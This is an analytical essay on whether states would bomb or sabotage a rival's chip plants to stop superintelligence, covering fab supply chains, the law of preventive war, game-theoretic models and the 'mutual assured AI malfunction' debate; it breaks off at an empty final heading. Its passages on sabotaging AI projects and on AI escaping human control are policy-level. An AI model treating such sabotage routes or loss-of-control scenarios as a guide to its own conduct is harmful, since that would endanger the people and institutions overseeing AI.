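# Military strikes on a rival's chip plants to stop superhuman AI

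## Chip plants, AI and the meaning of a preventive strike

A chip plant, or fab, is a factory that makes semiconductor chips on silicon wafers. The most capable AI systems run on chips from a handful of these plants, most of them in Taiwan. For more than a decade, a few writers on technology and strategy have asked whether this dependence would lead a state to attack a rival's chip supply to stop the rival if it feared the rival was building superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks). As far as anyone has reported, no state has attacked a chip plant for that reason.

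Most of the published argument concerns data centres, the buildings where AI chips run, and it needs adjusting before it applies to chip plants. Data centres hold the chips that a state or company already uses to train and run AI systems. Chip plants hold almost none of these, so bombing one would reduce the supply of new chips but leave those already in use.

### From wafer to AI chip

A chip plant builds circuits in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Machines lay down a film of material, print a pattern on it with light, etch along the pattern and repeat, for hundreds of steps over months. One wafer yields many chips, and the number depends on the area of each chip and how many pass their tests, as Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026) explains. Makers label each generation of their process in nanometres (7, 5, 3 and now 2), but the label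 does not describe the size of every feature, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. A leading-edge chip comes from the most advanced process in volume production, and the best AI chips are made with that process or one just behind it.

The printing step is called lithography. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells machines that print with it.

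An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory as well as a processor. This memory consists of stacks of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, placed close to the processor to supply it with a lot of data very quickly. Three companies dominate the market. *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives SK hynix 50% of revenue for the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18% (the estimates add up to 101). Samsung may already have overtaken SK hynix. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (Kwon, 2026) reports that the investment bank Bernstein puts Samsung ahead in the third quarter by $8.7 billion to $7.6 billion, though Bernstein based this estimate on regional export statistics, not company accounts. Either way, these two South Korean companies take more than four-fifths of the revenue.

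Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory in one module so that they can exchange data over a very short distance. The version that matters most for AI is CoWoS ("chip-on-wafer-on-substrate"), from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Packaging has also been a bottleneck. *tsmc at the center of the ai boom*, from the investor newsletter longyield, cites a Deloitte projection that CoWoS capacity would double from about 35,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 70,000 by the end of 2025. Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, holds roughly 60% of that capacity, according to *TSMC's $265B Arizona Bet Reshapes Global AI Hardware Race* (Hart, 2026). Neither source is strong, so the figures are best read as orders of magnitude.

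Few companies do any of this because it takes so much money and time. TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion on its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Its chairman, C.C. Wei, said that developing a new process, building the capacity and bringing it up to volume now takes five to seven years, and that "there are no shortcuts." A newcomer would have to spend on that scale for years before selling any leading-edge chips.

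### Where the plants are

TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.72 billion, and Market Business News reports that 79% of its wafer revenue came from 7-nanometre and newer processes. UA.News' *TSMC розпочала п’яту фазу чипового кампусу в Аризоні за $265 млрд* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that TSMC makes over 90% of the world's advanced chips and that nearly all its 2-nanometre chips come from Taiwan. "Advanced" has no fixed meaning there, so the 90% is a rough guide, but nobody seriously disputes TSMC's dominance. The Washington analysts Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) called TSMC the only company then making chips at the scale and precision that frontier AI needs, in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*.

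The main American answer is a TSMC campus in Phoenix, Arizona. TSMC announced it in 2020 as a single $12 billion plant. By December 2026, when President Trump attended the groundbreaking for a fifth phase, the plan had grown to $265 billion. IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026) lists ten chip plants, two advanced packaging plants and a research centre. Most of this has not been built yet. The first plant has produced chips in volume since late 2024, on a 4-nanometre process that Nvidia also uses for AI chips. The second plant's building is up and machines are arriving. Trading Center gives the third quarter of 2027 as the target for 3-nanometre production there. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that TSMC plans to move equipment into the third plant in September 2027. The company hopes to produce 2-nanometre chips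 there in volume by the end of the decade.

Chips made in Phoenix may still have to cross the Pacific twice before they reach American customers. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick pointed out in August 2025 that until Arizona has its own advanced packaging, its chips must go to Taiwan for that step. They thought the United States was unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. TSMC's construction also suggests continued dependence, since 13 of the 20 plants it is now building are in Taiwan, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026).

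China has a separate and weaker chain. Huawei designs the Ascend line of AI processors, and SMIC, the country's largest foundry, makes them. American export controls stop TSMC from making leading-edge chips for China's biggest technology companies, so these companies depend on SMIC. Hart places SMIC's best stable process one to two generations behind TSMC's. This seems to understate the gap, since analysts generally class that process, N+2, with the 7-nanometre generation, and TSMC has since gone through 5 and 3 to 2. The main obstacle is lithography. China cannot buy ASML's EUV machines, and the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that it therefore cannot make advanced chips at scale and at a sensible cost.

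The gap is narrower in memory chips. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) puts China's CXMT at 9% of the whole DRAM market, against 38% for Samsung and 29% for SK hynix. Counterpoint Research, which produced those figures, thinks CXMT's share could shrink as the Korean makers begin to supply HBM4, the latest high-bandwidth memory.

So the two countries most likely to fear each other's AI would face very different decisions. China would have to strike Taiwan to cut off the chips behind American AI. It claims the island as its own territory, and the United States has no treaty obligation to defend it. The United States would have to strike the mainland of a nuclear power to cut off the chips behind Chinese AI. The American strike would also destroy less, since the Chinese plants make fewer and worse AI chips, but China has few other places to get replacements.

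Each plant that opens in Arizona reduces the asymmetry by moving a little of America's chip supply onto American soil, where a Chinese attack would carry the same kind of risk as an American attack on SMIC.

### Preemptive or preventive

Writers often call a strike on a rival's chip plants "preemptive". The word has a narrower meaning in law and strategy, and whether the attacker can claim self-defence depends on that difference.

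A preemptive strike is an attack on an enemy believed to be about to attack. The standard test of whether an attack is imminent comes from a dispute between Britain and the United States. In December 1837 a British force crossed the Niagara River and burned the American steamer *Caroline*, which had been carrying supplies to Canadian rebels. Britain pleaded self-defence. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, answered in 1841 that Britain would have to show a need that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that it had used no more force than that need justified. International lawyers still call this the Caroline test. Some hold that the United Nations Charter of 1945, which allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", rules out striking first altogether, but those who do allow it mostly use Webster's standard.

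A preventive strike aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, even though the rival is not about to attack. Political scientists trace the motive to a commitment problem. A rising state may promise not to abuse its future strength, but it cannot bind itself to keep that promise, so its rival may prefer fighting now to being in a worse position later. AI raises the same fear. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick quote David Sacks, President Trump's chief adviser on AI at the time, saying that neither the United States nor China can risk the other gaining a "decisive advantage". In this debate, the phrase usually means a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers.

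By these definitions, an attack on a chip plant to delay superintelligence is clearly preventive. After a wafer leaves the plant, somebody has to package the chips, install them, train a model on them and then decide to use that model against another country. There is time to deliberate at every stage. A strike on a data centre in the last days of a training run would at least be closer in time to the danger.

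One can reply that the victim may have no chance to respond once superintelligence exists, so the threat should count as imminent at the last moment when anyone can still stop it. The Bush administration argued similarly about hostile states with weapons of mass destruction in its 2002 National Security Strategy, and many lawyers objected that the argument lets a state go to war over a forecast. The argument also works poorly for chip plants, because by that last moment the rival already has the chips it needs, and a strike on the plant can do nothing about them. Such a strike works only if it comes early, when nobody can call the threat imminent.

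Writers often call preventive action "preemptive". Ferguson writes that Xi Jinping might reasonably expect the United States to act "preemptively" before China completes its arms buildup, which is close to a textbook description of preventive war. He then calls taking control of the Taiwan Strait and TSMC, by seizure rather than bombing, the most obvious "preemptive" move open to Beijing. He also mentions an American cyber-attack that China might want to forestall. "Preemptive" would fit if Beijing had signs that such an attack was coming, but he describes only a fear that one might come some day. Mutual assured AI malfunction is a proposed deterrence regime in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, and that sabotage is preventive by design.

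### The essay of 2012

The idea that chip plants are the weak point in the progress of computing predates the current AI race. In 2012 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Slowing Moore's Law*, asked whether anyone could deliberately slow the doubling of transistors on a chip. His worry was brain emulation, the simulation of a whole human brain in software, which some people regarded as an existential risk. Estimates of the computing power it would need ran from 10^18 to 10^43 operations per second, so it depended on cheap and ever faster chips. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) written from scratch might need far less computing power, if someone found good enough algorithms. Slowing chip progress would therefore make AGI more likely to arrive *before* emulated brains. He did not claim that this would be good, only that one could ask how to bring it about.

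The AI systems of 2026 are not emulated brains, but they also turned out to need enormous computing power. Under that premise, this need was the weak point of brain emulation, and AI now has the same weak point.

The case for chip plants as a weak point was economic. A new plant cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion by 2010, and TSMC was planning one at more than $26 billion, roughly the cost of the Manhattan Project in 2012 dollars. Twenty companies had manufactured chips at the 130-nanometre generation, but only five had at 22 or 20. Gwern correctly expected this concentration to continue because it came from economies of scale. His suggestion that a single plant might cost more than $100 billion in the 2020s or 2030s looks high so far, since the entire Arizona programme, including packaging and research, averages $26.5 billion for each of its ten chip plants.

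Gwern used hard drives to show that a shock can do lasting harm to a concentrated industry. In October 2011, floods hit Thailand, where a quarter of the world's hard drives were made. Prices jumped, and the storage company Backblaze did not see its September 2011 cost per gigabyte again until September 2013. Prices did not then fall faster to make up for the lost time. Gwern had assumed only that they would resume falling at their old rate, but by August 2014 a dollar bought less than half the storage he had predicted. This evidence is only suggestive, because the drive makers were merging into three companies over the same years, which by itself would have weakened competition.

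Gwern thought that states could exploit the plants' weakness but terrorists could not. Guarding a plant against a small armed group costs little compared with the plant, such groups rarely hold together or achieve their aims, and if they did succeed in one country, the industry would rebuild elsewhere within years. States have the forces and the staying power, and in 2012 every leading-edge plant was in the United States or within reach of its military. Gwern saw that this would no longer be true if China built leading plants on its mainland, and he thought there was only a remote possibility that Beijing would agree to any joint restraint.

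Gwern acknowledged in a note that the computer scientist Anthony Berglas had already proposed a legal ban on making faster processors, to deprive AI of computing power. Berglas later stopped believing that such limits could work.

People tend to forget that Gwern's essay predicted with "~100% confidence" that no state would ever make a conventional attack on chip plants to delay AGI. He based this on the American nuclear monopoly after 1945. The US government knew that the bomb worked and that Stalin wanted one, and it heard proposals to strike first, but it chose an arms race instead. (He calls the case for such a strike one for "preempting" the Cold War, though it too would have been preventive.) If the United States held back then, he reasoned, no state would act on the much more speculative danger of AGI. The precedent is serious, but one decision by one government cannot support near-certainty.

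Gwern also doubted that anyone could build a competitive chip plant in secret, because such plants are so large and their construction is so unusual. An AI project may be much harder for outsiders to detect, since it consists of researchers, code, and data centers that look the same from outside whatever they are computing. A frightened state that cannot see a rival's AI project might therefore target its chip plants instead.

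## The view that a rival's bid would be attacked

The belief that a state would attack a rival's bid for superintelligence draws on a general theory of why wars happen. War destroys things that both sides value, so some settlement would nearly always leave both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments so often fail to reach such a settlement. One reason he gave was that each side knows its own strength and resolve better than the other does, and may gain by bluffing. Another was that a rising state cannot bind itself to the promises it makes today, which is known as the commitment problem. Robert Powell developed this idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) treats Powell's paper as the standard example of how a shift in power can make negotiations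 fail even when each side knows everything about the other.

### Why a declining state might fight

In a simple model of the mechanism, two states divide a prize worth 1 a year, such as territory or influence. If the declining state fights now, it wins the whole prize for good with probability p, and the war reduces its income by c a year either way. It discounts the future, valuing a unit next year at δ today, so a steady income of x a year is worth x/(1 − δ) in total. War is therefore worth (p − c)/(1 − δ) to it.

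If it waits, its chance of winning falls by Δ after this year. From then on the rising state can keep it quiet by giving it only what it could still get by fighting. That is p − Δ − c a year, or nothing at all once the figure drops below zero. The rising state can try to make up for this in advance, but the most it can hand over this year is the whole prize. So the declining state fights if

(p − c)/(1 − δ) > 1 + δ · max(0, p − Δ − c)/(1 − δ)

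If p = 0.5, c = 0.2 and δ = 0.9, war is worth 3 to the declining state. If that state expects its chance of winning to drop from 0.5 to 0.3 next year, the rising state will then be able to buy peace for 0.1 a year. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, and the declining state attacks. The rising state would rather pay 0.3 a year for ever, which is also worth 3 to the declining state and would avoid the war. But both states know that in a year it will have no reason to pay more than 0.1. With these numbers, any fall above about 0.08 is enough to start a war. If the declining state is more patient, with δ = 0.95, a fall above about 0.04 is enough.

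If the loss from war is 0.4 a year or more, no fall in power is large enough to make the declining state attack, because fighting is then worth at most 1 to it. The rising state can match that by giving up the whole prize for one year, and the declining state's payoff after that cannot be below zero.

That last step assumes that a state that falls behind loses only its share of the prize, but it might also lose, for instance, its government or its independence. If being overtaken is worth −0.1 a year instead of 0, the losses from fighting at which war stops being worthwhile rise from 0.4 to 0.49.

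| Yearly cost of war | Fall that leads to war if being overtaken is worth 0 | Fall that leads to war if being overtaken is worth −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | above 0.08 | above 0.08 |
| 0.3 | above 0.09 | above 0.09 |
| 0.4 | none | above 0.10 |
| 0.45 | none | above 0.11 |
| 0.49 or more | none | none |

The numbers are invented, and nobody can measure these quantities for real governments. Still, the model shows how much the decision to attack depends on the damage a war would do. Above a certain level of damage, even a total collapse of the state's military position does not make fighting worthwhile, unless being overtaken would take away something the state already has. Anyone who predicts an attack on a nuclear power therefore has to believe either that the war would stay limited or that being overtaken would be worse than an unlimited war. People who predict such an attack tend to believe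 both.

### Whether superintelligence fits the model

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that AI would aggravate both of the problems Fearon described. Nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments could each go to war believing they would probably win. AI could also shift power very fast. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then speed up the research further, so a small lead could become a decisive advantage before anyone caught up. In the model, this shift in power is a large Δ that arrives within a year or two.

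Some analysts fear that a superhuman AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through, and so end the rival's ability to retaliate. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains differing views on this. In it, Fearon doubts that AI could free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. Karl Mueller points out that governments act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thinks a rival is about to gain the ability to disarm it in a first strike has the same motive to attack as one that is right. Miles Brundage similarly warns that a state with this belief could feel an "imperative to strike first".

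The obvious remedy is for the leading state to promise restraint, and Patell and Guest looked for ways to make that promise believable. They focus on the United States, whose rivals fear what they call "trampling", the use of AI to end another country's independence. A public promise is more believable if voters or allies would punish the government for breaking it. But the punishment would have to outweigh the gains from dominating everyone else, and a country with that much power would have little to fear from its allies. American voters might not mind if their government broke a promise to an adversary. Intentions can also change, since another president may take over or the same one may grow more ambitious as dominance comes within reach.

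Patell and Guest conclude that a credible promise is very hard to make if everyone is certain that the United States will get such power, and easier if rivals have doubts. The model gives the same result. Suppose the declining state will learn next year whether its chance of winning will fall by 0.3 or stay the same. If the cost of war is 0.2, a one-in-four chance of the fall is not quite enough to make it fight, but a one-in-three chance is. A modest reassurance could therefore prevent a war even if the declining state still feared the fall.

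### The motives for racing

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the case for racing to superintelligence also gives rivals a reason to attack. Advocates of racing want an American programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended one for AGI. Katzke and Futerman do not themselves claim that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, but they point out that anyone who wants to race must believe it would. Racers must also believe that governments understand this, since otherwise there would be nobody to race against. A leader in Beijing or Moscow who accepts both points has a strong reason to stop the American project by force.

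They give an example of how a government concerned only with its own security could talk itself into racing. It sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. By the same arithmetic, a state that sees a 20% chance of ending up at a rival's mercy should accept a strike that carries less than a 20% risk of ruin, provided the strike would remove the danger.

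Katzke and Futerman think an attacker might well estimate the risk that low. The United States would also want to avoid a nuclear exchange, so the attacker could hope to keep the war limited by using conventional weapons or cyberattacks. They name both semiconductor plants and data centres as possible targets, but don't say how the effects of losing each would differ.

They see few ways for the United States to race without running this risk. Its adversaries might not attack if they fail to grasp what is at stake, but then the United States has no reason to race. They think hiding the project is unlikely to work, because its power demand, supply chains and researchers' movements would all give it away. Adversaries might also hold back because they expect to win, but the race would then be so close that nobody could spare time for safety. If rivals can steal the trained model, they have no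 need to attack, but the American lead is worth little, and preventing theft gives them more reason to attack.

This argument is about consistency, so it is strongest against people who already favour racing. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage can reject both the race and the attack. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, in which states that had fallen behind regularly went to war with the leader. The game is weak evidence of how governments would act, because its players did not face the destruction of a real war.

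### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known version of the view is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They named it "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

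*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is already the default, because AI projects are easy to sabotage and no great power would let a rival make itself unbeatable. It then recommends that governments make the arrangement more explicit and therefore safer.

The escalation ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues describe starts with espionage. The next step is covert sabotage, in which hackers spoil a training run or insiders tamper with the model, its data or the plants that make the chips. A state that needs to do more can openly launch cyberattacks on the cooling of data centres or on nearby power stations. After that come physical attacks on data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "likely unnecessary", and then wider hostilities, with threats against targets unrelated to AI. The ladder therefore lists chip plants as a target for covert sabotage,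 while the physical attacks it describes are on data centres.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) responds to the criticism that governments lack the foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when little is at stake. They see no reason to think that Chinese analysts are less alert than American ones. Critics also object that nobody today regards an AI project as a provocation. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms follow strategic realities, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They even say that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence.

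Other critics had argued that MAIM lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence work, such as certain retaliation and a known attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not need them, since the saboteur acts before the rival succeeds and does not have to identify itself.

The sharpest criticism came from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, the American research institute. They argue that a threatened state would lose its AI programme whether it halted the work itself or a rival sabotaged it, so it might as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that pressure can still slow a determined state. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research. It might also switch to less alarming methods if its rivals aimed their threats at "intelligence recursion", Hendrycks and Khoja's term for AI research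 that runs without humans. And if it ignored every warning, other states would know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps".

They do not say what those steps are, yet whether a state would use bombs depends on them. Most of the defence concerns cheap and deniable sabotage, and that part is persuasive because states already sabotage each other in this way. But the better sabotage works, the less reason a state has to bomb. A physical attack becomes likely only when milder measures have failed against a rival that has protected its project well and shown that it will not back down.

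Hendrycks and Khoja mention that Russia, or another nation with a weak AI programme, might prefer preventive war to climbing the escalation ladder if it gave up hope of either disrupting the leaders or stealing their models.

### Sabotage as an equilibrium

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Philip Root of RAND models the rivalry between the United States and China as a series of formal games. The simplest is a prisoner's dilemma in which each state either cooperates or sabotages the other. Growth is highest if both cooperate, but each state does better by sabotaging, whether the other cooperates or not. Mutual sabotage is therefore the equilibrium, because neither state can gain by stopping alone.

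Root then adds complications that make the rivalry worse: "wonder weapons" that come with an AI breakthrough, the option of striking first, and repetition of the game. The effect of repetition is surprising, because it usually helps cooperation by letting each side punish the other later. A plausible explanation is that a state that has lost decisively gets no later round in which to punish anyone. The conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that build up over time and threaten both sides, such as AI that escapes control or spreads to others.

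Katzke and Futerman start from those shared risks and arrive at a different game, a trust dilemma. In their table, two states that both hold back get 10 each, and two that both race get 1 each. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one left behind gets 0. (The printed table lists the last two payoffs in the reverse of the usual order, but the text makes the meaning clear.) Racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint because the winner still risks war, losing control of its AI, and a takeover of the state by whoever commands the AI. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than one chance in nine that its rival will too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it should race however likely its rival is to hold back.

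Bad behaviour means sabotaging the other state in Root's game and racing in Katzke and Futerman's. The result of both games depends on whether a government would rather win alone or have nobody win. Both works assume an answer when they choose their payoffs, so neither can show how a real government would rank the outcomes.

### The argument as premises

The clearest statement of what has to be true comes from Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, takes the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and gives each premise a probability:

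1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. If so, China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
3. If China does that, the United States will back down instead of risking a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying Delaney's estimates gives about 25% for the whole of MAIM. The first two give 42%, his implied estimate of the chance that China would act and do real damage. That figure covers everything from hacking to nuclear weapons. Delaney thinks each harsher measure is much less likely than the one before, and assassinations and missile strikes are well down the list. He gives no number for missile strikes, but it must be far below 42%.

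The first premise depends on how fast AI advances. If progress is too fast, China may not notice in time, and if it is too slow, the United States may never get far enough ahead to threaten anyone. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months or years would give China time to respond. He also notes that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence.

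By Delaney's figures, the second and third premises are equally weak, but a prediction of attack depends on the second, which also faces more objections. China would fear retaliation, especially because the United States apparently could not tell whether a long-range Chinese missile carried a nuclear warhead. China might expect to catch up by copying or stealing. American companies could add computing power gradually, so that no single step justified an attack. Strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside current practice. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND analyst, goes further and calls the threat in MAIM not credible, because neither country could carry it out without using nuclear weapons.

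Delaney's best reply is that China would start with something less than missiles, such as cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would test the limits of the American response. He adds that an attack on American data centres would seem much less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. Both points make some kind of attack more likely, but they do not make it likely that China would bomb the American mainland in peacetime.

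The premises also depend on one another. Delaney multiplies their probabilities as if they were largely independent, but he says China will be less willing to act if it expects the United States to escalate. A US government that looked unlikely to back down would therefore lower the second probability as well as the third.

### From data centres to chip plants

Delaney's list of actions doesn't mention chip plants. Apart from the phrase in Katzke and Futerman, the main link in this literature between sabotaging AI and attacking its suppliers is a remark by Hendrycks and Khoja. They call the supply chains for the best AI hardware so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years. If they are right, a state could slow a rival this way, but it would choose to do so only if several further things were true.

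The attacker must have a reason to strike the chip plant rather than the data centre. It might be unable to find or reach the rival's AI project, or the rival might have spread its computing over too many sites to hit.

A strike on chip plants would also work only if the rival still needed chips that nobody had made yet. But the warning sign that Hendrycks and Khoja propose, an intelligence recursion, would start on installed compute, the AI chips a state or company already has running. They expect a recursion to take months to years to produce superintelligence. A strike on the plants after it started would come too late unless the recursion took years, because a shortage of new chips would take time to matter.

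Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage only if it arrived in a sudden leap, since rivals could match or disrupt a gradual improvement. But new chips matter least in a sudden leap, so a strike on chip plants would do the least good in the scenario where the fear that would justify it is greatest, unless the strike came years before the leap.

An intelligence explosion might itself need many more chips, which would avoid this problem. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AI could speed up the design and manufacture of its own hardware, as well as its software. Delaney thinks chip production could still grow by many orders of magnitude. If the decisive part of the explosion depended on making new chips, losing its chip plants would hurt a rival even after the explosion had begun. Hardly anyone has argued this about chip plants, although it would be the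 strongest reason to extend the argument to them.

A threat against a chip plant is also harder to make conditional on a rival's conduct than a threat against a data centre. A state can threaten to strike a data centre if it runs a forbidden kind of research and to leave it alone otherwise. But a chip plant supplies many customers for uses unrelated to superintelligence, and to be sure of an effect, the attacker would have to strike it before the forbidden research started. The rival could reasonably conclude that the attacker objected to its having a chip industry at all, and that restraint would not keep the plant safe.

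Finally, the delay has to benefit the attacker more than the strike harms it. In the model above, war settles the matter permanently, whereas bombing a factory only delays the rival. Suppose the declining state's payoff would fall from 0.3 a year to 0.1. Preventing that fall permanently is worth 1.8 to the state, but postponing it by three years is worth only about 0.5, or 27% as much. A seven-year delay would be worth about half as much as permanent prevention.

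Those figures assume that the extra years are the attacker's only gain. China could also use them to catch up, in which case the drop might never come. Russia would have much less use for them. Yet Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack an American project, because Russia has no other way to compete in AI.

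## The view that states would hold back

Governments fear the growing strength of their rivals far more often than they go to war over it. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, writes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that the AI race would cause a war only if it gave some leader a motive to use force and that leader then decided force was a good idea despite its likely consequences. People who expect an attack write mainly about the motive. Sceptics think the motive is weaker than it looks, and that few leaders would act on it anyway.

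### What would push a state to attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) analyse what would move a government towards or away from a preventive attack. They leave aside whether AGI is near and consider what would follow politically if progress continued. By AGI they mean AI that can match or exceed humans across a broad range of tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. They later revised the paper as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, discussed the revised version in his newsletter and quoted the four variables on which it rests (Clark 2025, *Import AI 430*).

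The pressure to attack depends largely on the shift in power that leaders expect. It is greatest if they think AGI will quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that whoever gets it first will stay ahead. It falls if they expect AI to spread slowly through economies and armed forces, because a state that is behind would then have time to catch up.

Leaders also have to consider the second and third variables, how well an attack would work and what it would cost. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres to make attacks less attractive. This advice is hard to apply to chip plants, because they cost too much for any country to build many spares. A rival's chip industry therefore offers fewer and more obvious targets than its data centres.

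The remaining variable is how inevitable leaders think conflict with the rival is, whether through open war or through excessive demands once the rival is stronger. The model in the previous section left this out because its rising state always takes as much as it can get. Real governments do not always expect a rising rival to do so. Britain let the United States overtake it around 1900 without a fight, partly because it saw little reason to expect an American attack.

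Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios in which these pressures might lead to military action. They concluded that war is improbable in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting it. The second conclusion is unexpected, because most of the debate, including the debate about MAIM, concerns the state that is behind. But it makes sense, because a state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and may expect its new military strength to make an attack easier, whereas a state that is behind has to act on a forecast, against an opponent that may already be stronger.

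Chip plants are also a better target for a state trying to keep a monopoly on AGI than for one trying to break it. Losing the source of new chips would hurt a rival that still has to build up computing power more than a leader that already has plenty of chips. If the United States reached AGI first, a US strike on the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would therefore be more likely than a Chinese attack on American AI, the scenario in most of the literature.

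The working paper and the revised version reach the same findings in different words. The working paper refers to preventive *war*. The revised version still puts the probability of war as low, but it compares keeping a monopoly with preventing one in terms of preventive *attacks*. The difference matters for chip plants because a state could bomb one plant, suffer a limited reprisal and stop there, and the probability of that could be higher than a low probability of war suggests.

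The revised version also describes when restraint would fail. Leaders "might roll the iron dice" if they believed both that a rival's AGI would leave them permanently at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and that they could prevent this by force without starting a general war that might destroy them anyway.

### Why nuclear weapons limit the loss

James Fearon, whose theory of war the previous section set out, argues that even if AGI made a country enormously rich, its wealth would not let it conquer another nuclear power or force that power to give up something vital. His chapter in Kreps and colleagues starts from Thomas Schelling's 1966 point that nuclear weapons changed strategy because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion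 far too dangerous. The United States has a much larger nuclear arsenal but has not been able to make North Korea disarm.

To escape this, the country with AGI would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or build a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to succeed, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. If a plan had 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, all of them would work only 37% of the time. AGI might make the steps more reliable, but Fearon doubts it could even give its owner a trustworthy estimate of the odds.

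The other side would also adapt. It could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or choose its routes of attack at random so that no intelligence could predict them. If the oceans became transparent, it could keep its missile submarines in large lakes, out of reach of the ships and aircraft that hunt them. Better missile defences would encourage it to deliver weapons in other ways, such as by smuggling small devices into the enemy's country in advance. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defence.

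Fearon admits he has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. He considers such an AGI fanciful, and adds that if one existed, nuclear weapons might not be among the world's five worst problems.

If he is right, the declining state has much less to lose than in the argument for attack. Suppose, in the model from the previous section, that nuclear weapons guarantee it a share v of the prize, so that only the remaining 1 − v is in dispute. The condition for an attack stays the same except that the yearly cost of war, c, becomes c/(1 − v), because the state would suffer the same losses for a smaller gain. With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, no fall in power makes fighting worthwhile if c/(1 − v) is 0.4 or more. With c = 0.2, war can therefore be worthwhile if the whole prize is in dispute, but not if nuclear weapons protect half of it.

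This does not rule out an attack, since Fearon says that nuclear powers can still fight major wars. He compares their conflicts to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation. The side that cares more about the issue can win even if its army is weaker. AGI could still help a state take territory its opponent does not regard as vital, and Fearon mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a case where better targeting might help the attacker. His argument also does more to weaken the motive for bombing a chip plant than to show that a state could not do it. A raid on a factory does not threaten a government's survival, so a threat of nuclear retaliation might not be credible.

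### Whether the threat of sabotage would work

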